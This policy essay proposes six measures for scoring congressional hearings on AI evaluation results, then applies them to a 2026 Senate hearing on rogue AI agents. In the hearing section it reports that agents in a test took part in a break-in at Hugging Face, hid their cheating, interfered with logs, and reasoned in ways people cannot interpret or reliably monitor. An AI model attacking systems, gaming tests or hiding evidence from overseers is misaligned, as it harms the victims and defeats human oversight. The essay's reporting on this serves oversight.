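Companies do respond to hearings, at least with publicity. *Political Costs and Strategic Corporate Communication* (Cuny, Kim and Mehta, 2022) examined 450 testimonies by 213 corporations from 2015 to 2019. In industries whose companies had testified at least three times in a year, the increase in advertising was 132% larger in the home areas of politicians on the committees involved than elsewhere. The gap was bigger when a chief executive testified or the hearing was more hostile.

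The researchers call this advertising an attempt to persuade voters that no new law is necessary. In 2018, the year Mark Zuckerberg testified about privacy, Facebook ran a campaign promising to "do more to keep you safe". The researchers did not test whether the advertising worked, or whether the companies changed anything else. If an AI developer responds to a hearing with a burst of safety advertisements, the committee has got the developer's attention but may not have changed how the developer tests its models.

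The threat of a law can change what companies do. *Coordinating on Lower Prices* (Ellison and Wolfram, 2006) found that during the 1993 health-care reform debate, the drug companies most vulnerable to price regulation were more likely to act to forestall it, most notably by coordinating on a specific percentage price increase. But these companies were reacting to a major reform plan, which is a bigger threat than a hearing.

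Studies of share prices disagree. The University of Arkansas' *Companies Benefit From Giving Congressional Testimony, Study Finds* reports that testifying raised companies' market value. A student thesis, *A source of new information*, found that share returns fell for 99 companies that testified between 2000 and 2005, most of all for politically sensitive companies and after Senate hearings. In any case, a share price reflects what investors expect a company to earn, which may have little to do with how well the company tests its products.

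Emily Loeb, a lawyer who handles congressional investigations, said hearings are one way for committee chairs to "effect change" when they have few chances to pass laws, according to Bloomberg Government's *Corporate Client Risks Rise With Increased Congressional Probes*. Her firm advises companies facing these investigations, so she knows the subject well but also benefits when companies worry about it.

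A committee could produce better evidence itself. If staff had results sheets for 24 tests but time to examine only 12 in public, they could choose the 12 by lot and later compare what developers did about those results with what they did about the other 12. One hearing would cover too few tests to show much, but several years of hearings might. Members would probably insist on choosing the most alarming results themselves, but staff could still fill the remaining places by lot.

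### A test for hearings on evaluation results

Staff can score a hearing on six measures. They can score the first four in a few weeks but need to wait until the next hearing to score the other two.

| Measure | How to measure it | How someone could game it |
|---|---|---|
| New facts on the record | Count relevant facts that were not in the written testimony or any earlier public document | A company holds back something harmless for its witness to reveal |
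| Documents released | List what the hearing led companies or agencies to release, and mark each document that fills a blank on a results sheet | A company releases thousands of useless pages |
| Share of questions that sought information | One person from each party labels every question separately, and staff publish the share and how often the two agreed | Members ask easy factual questions |
| Dated commitments | Count the promises in the log that have an action, a date and a way to check | A company promises to do what it already does |
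| Commitments kept after six months | Divide the number kept by the number due, counting "can't tell" as not kept | A company makes only easy promises, or sets dates after the next hearing |
| Changes in testing or release decisions | Compare each developer's tests, safeguards and releases before and after, and ask for the reason for each change | A company announces a change it had already planned |

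Suppose a developer made ten commitments, eight of which were due by September. If it kept six of those eight, missed one and sent no evidence on the other, it would score 75%. A competitor that made one trivial commitment and kept it would score 100%, so staff should publish the commitments next to the percentage.

The last measure is the most important and the hardest to attribute to a hearing. It would help if staff asked each developer beforehand, in confidence, what changes to its testing it already planned for the next six months, and didn't count those. A company could omit a plan so that it looked responsive later, but staff could ask for dated internal documents if a change seemed suspiciously quick. Even an unplanned change could be a response to a competitor or a lawsuit.

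Adding the six measures into one score would be a mistake, because ten minor facts could then outweigh a decision to delay a dangerous model. Someone outside the committee's staff should do the scoring, or at least check a sample. This could be GAO or a university researcher who takes no money from developers.

### The hearing of 30 September 2026

Josh Hawley's Senate hearing on rogue AI agents can be scored only in part as of December 2026.

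The hearing probably put few new facts on the record. METR's president, Chris Painter, testified that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents in the test that led to the Hugging Face break-in. Roughly 1,200 shared a message board and about 700 took part in the attack, but METR had already published those two figures in August. Liu reports that Painter also told senators the agents had spent days trying to hide their cheating, including by interfering with logs. To be sure what was new, staff would have to compare the full transcript with METR's assessment and the witnesses' earlier publications.

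Senators had no documents from OpenAI at the hearing, and it is unclear whether any have arrived since.

The share of questions that sought information is also unknown without the full transcript, because reporters pick out the most striking exchanges. At least one question drew out useful information. Senator Ruben Gallego asked Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research how far AI systems were from communicating in ways people could no longer clearly interpret. "Minus 12 months," Hobbhahn replied, explaining that researchers had already seen an OpenAI model reason in ways people could not fully understand. He added that nobody yet had a reliable way to monitor such systems. Hawley, by contrast, was mainly making an argument when he asked why developers shouldn't have to pay for damage their systems cause.

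News reports of the hearing mention no dated commitments, and OpenAI had no representative there to make one. Without a commitment from a developer, there will be nothing to check when the six months end on 30 March 2027.

We can't yet judge whether the hearing changed any testing or release decision. Six days after it, Jason Kwon described real-time monitoring of tests in Sydney, which is the kind of change a committee would want. But OpenAI was also concerned about the break-in, the lawsuit and the Australian government, so the hearing may not have been the reason.

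By this test, the hearing did poorly on commitments and perhaps on new facts. The test is not entirely fair, because Hawley was also arguing for a liability law. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, urged senators to consider strict liability when AI agents cause injury, death or damage to critical infrastructure. Under strict liability, a company pays for harm even if it was not careless. If that idea ends up in a bill in 2027, the hearing will have achieved something that none of the six measures covers.
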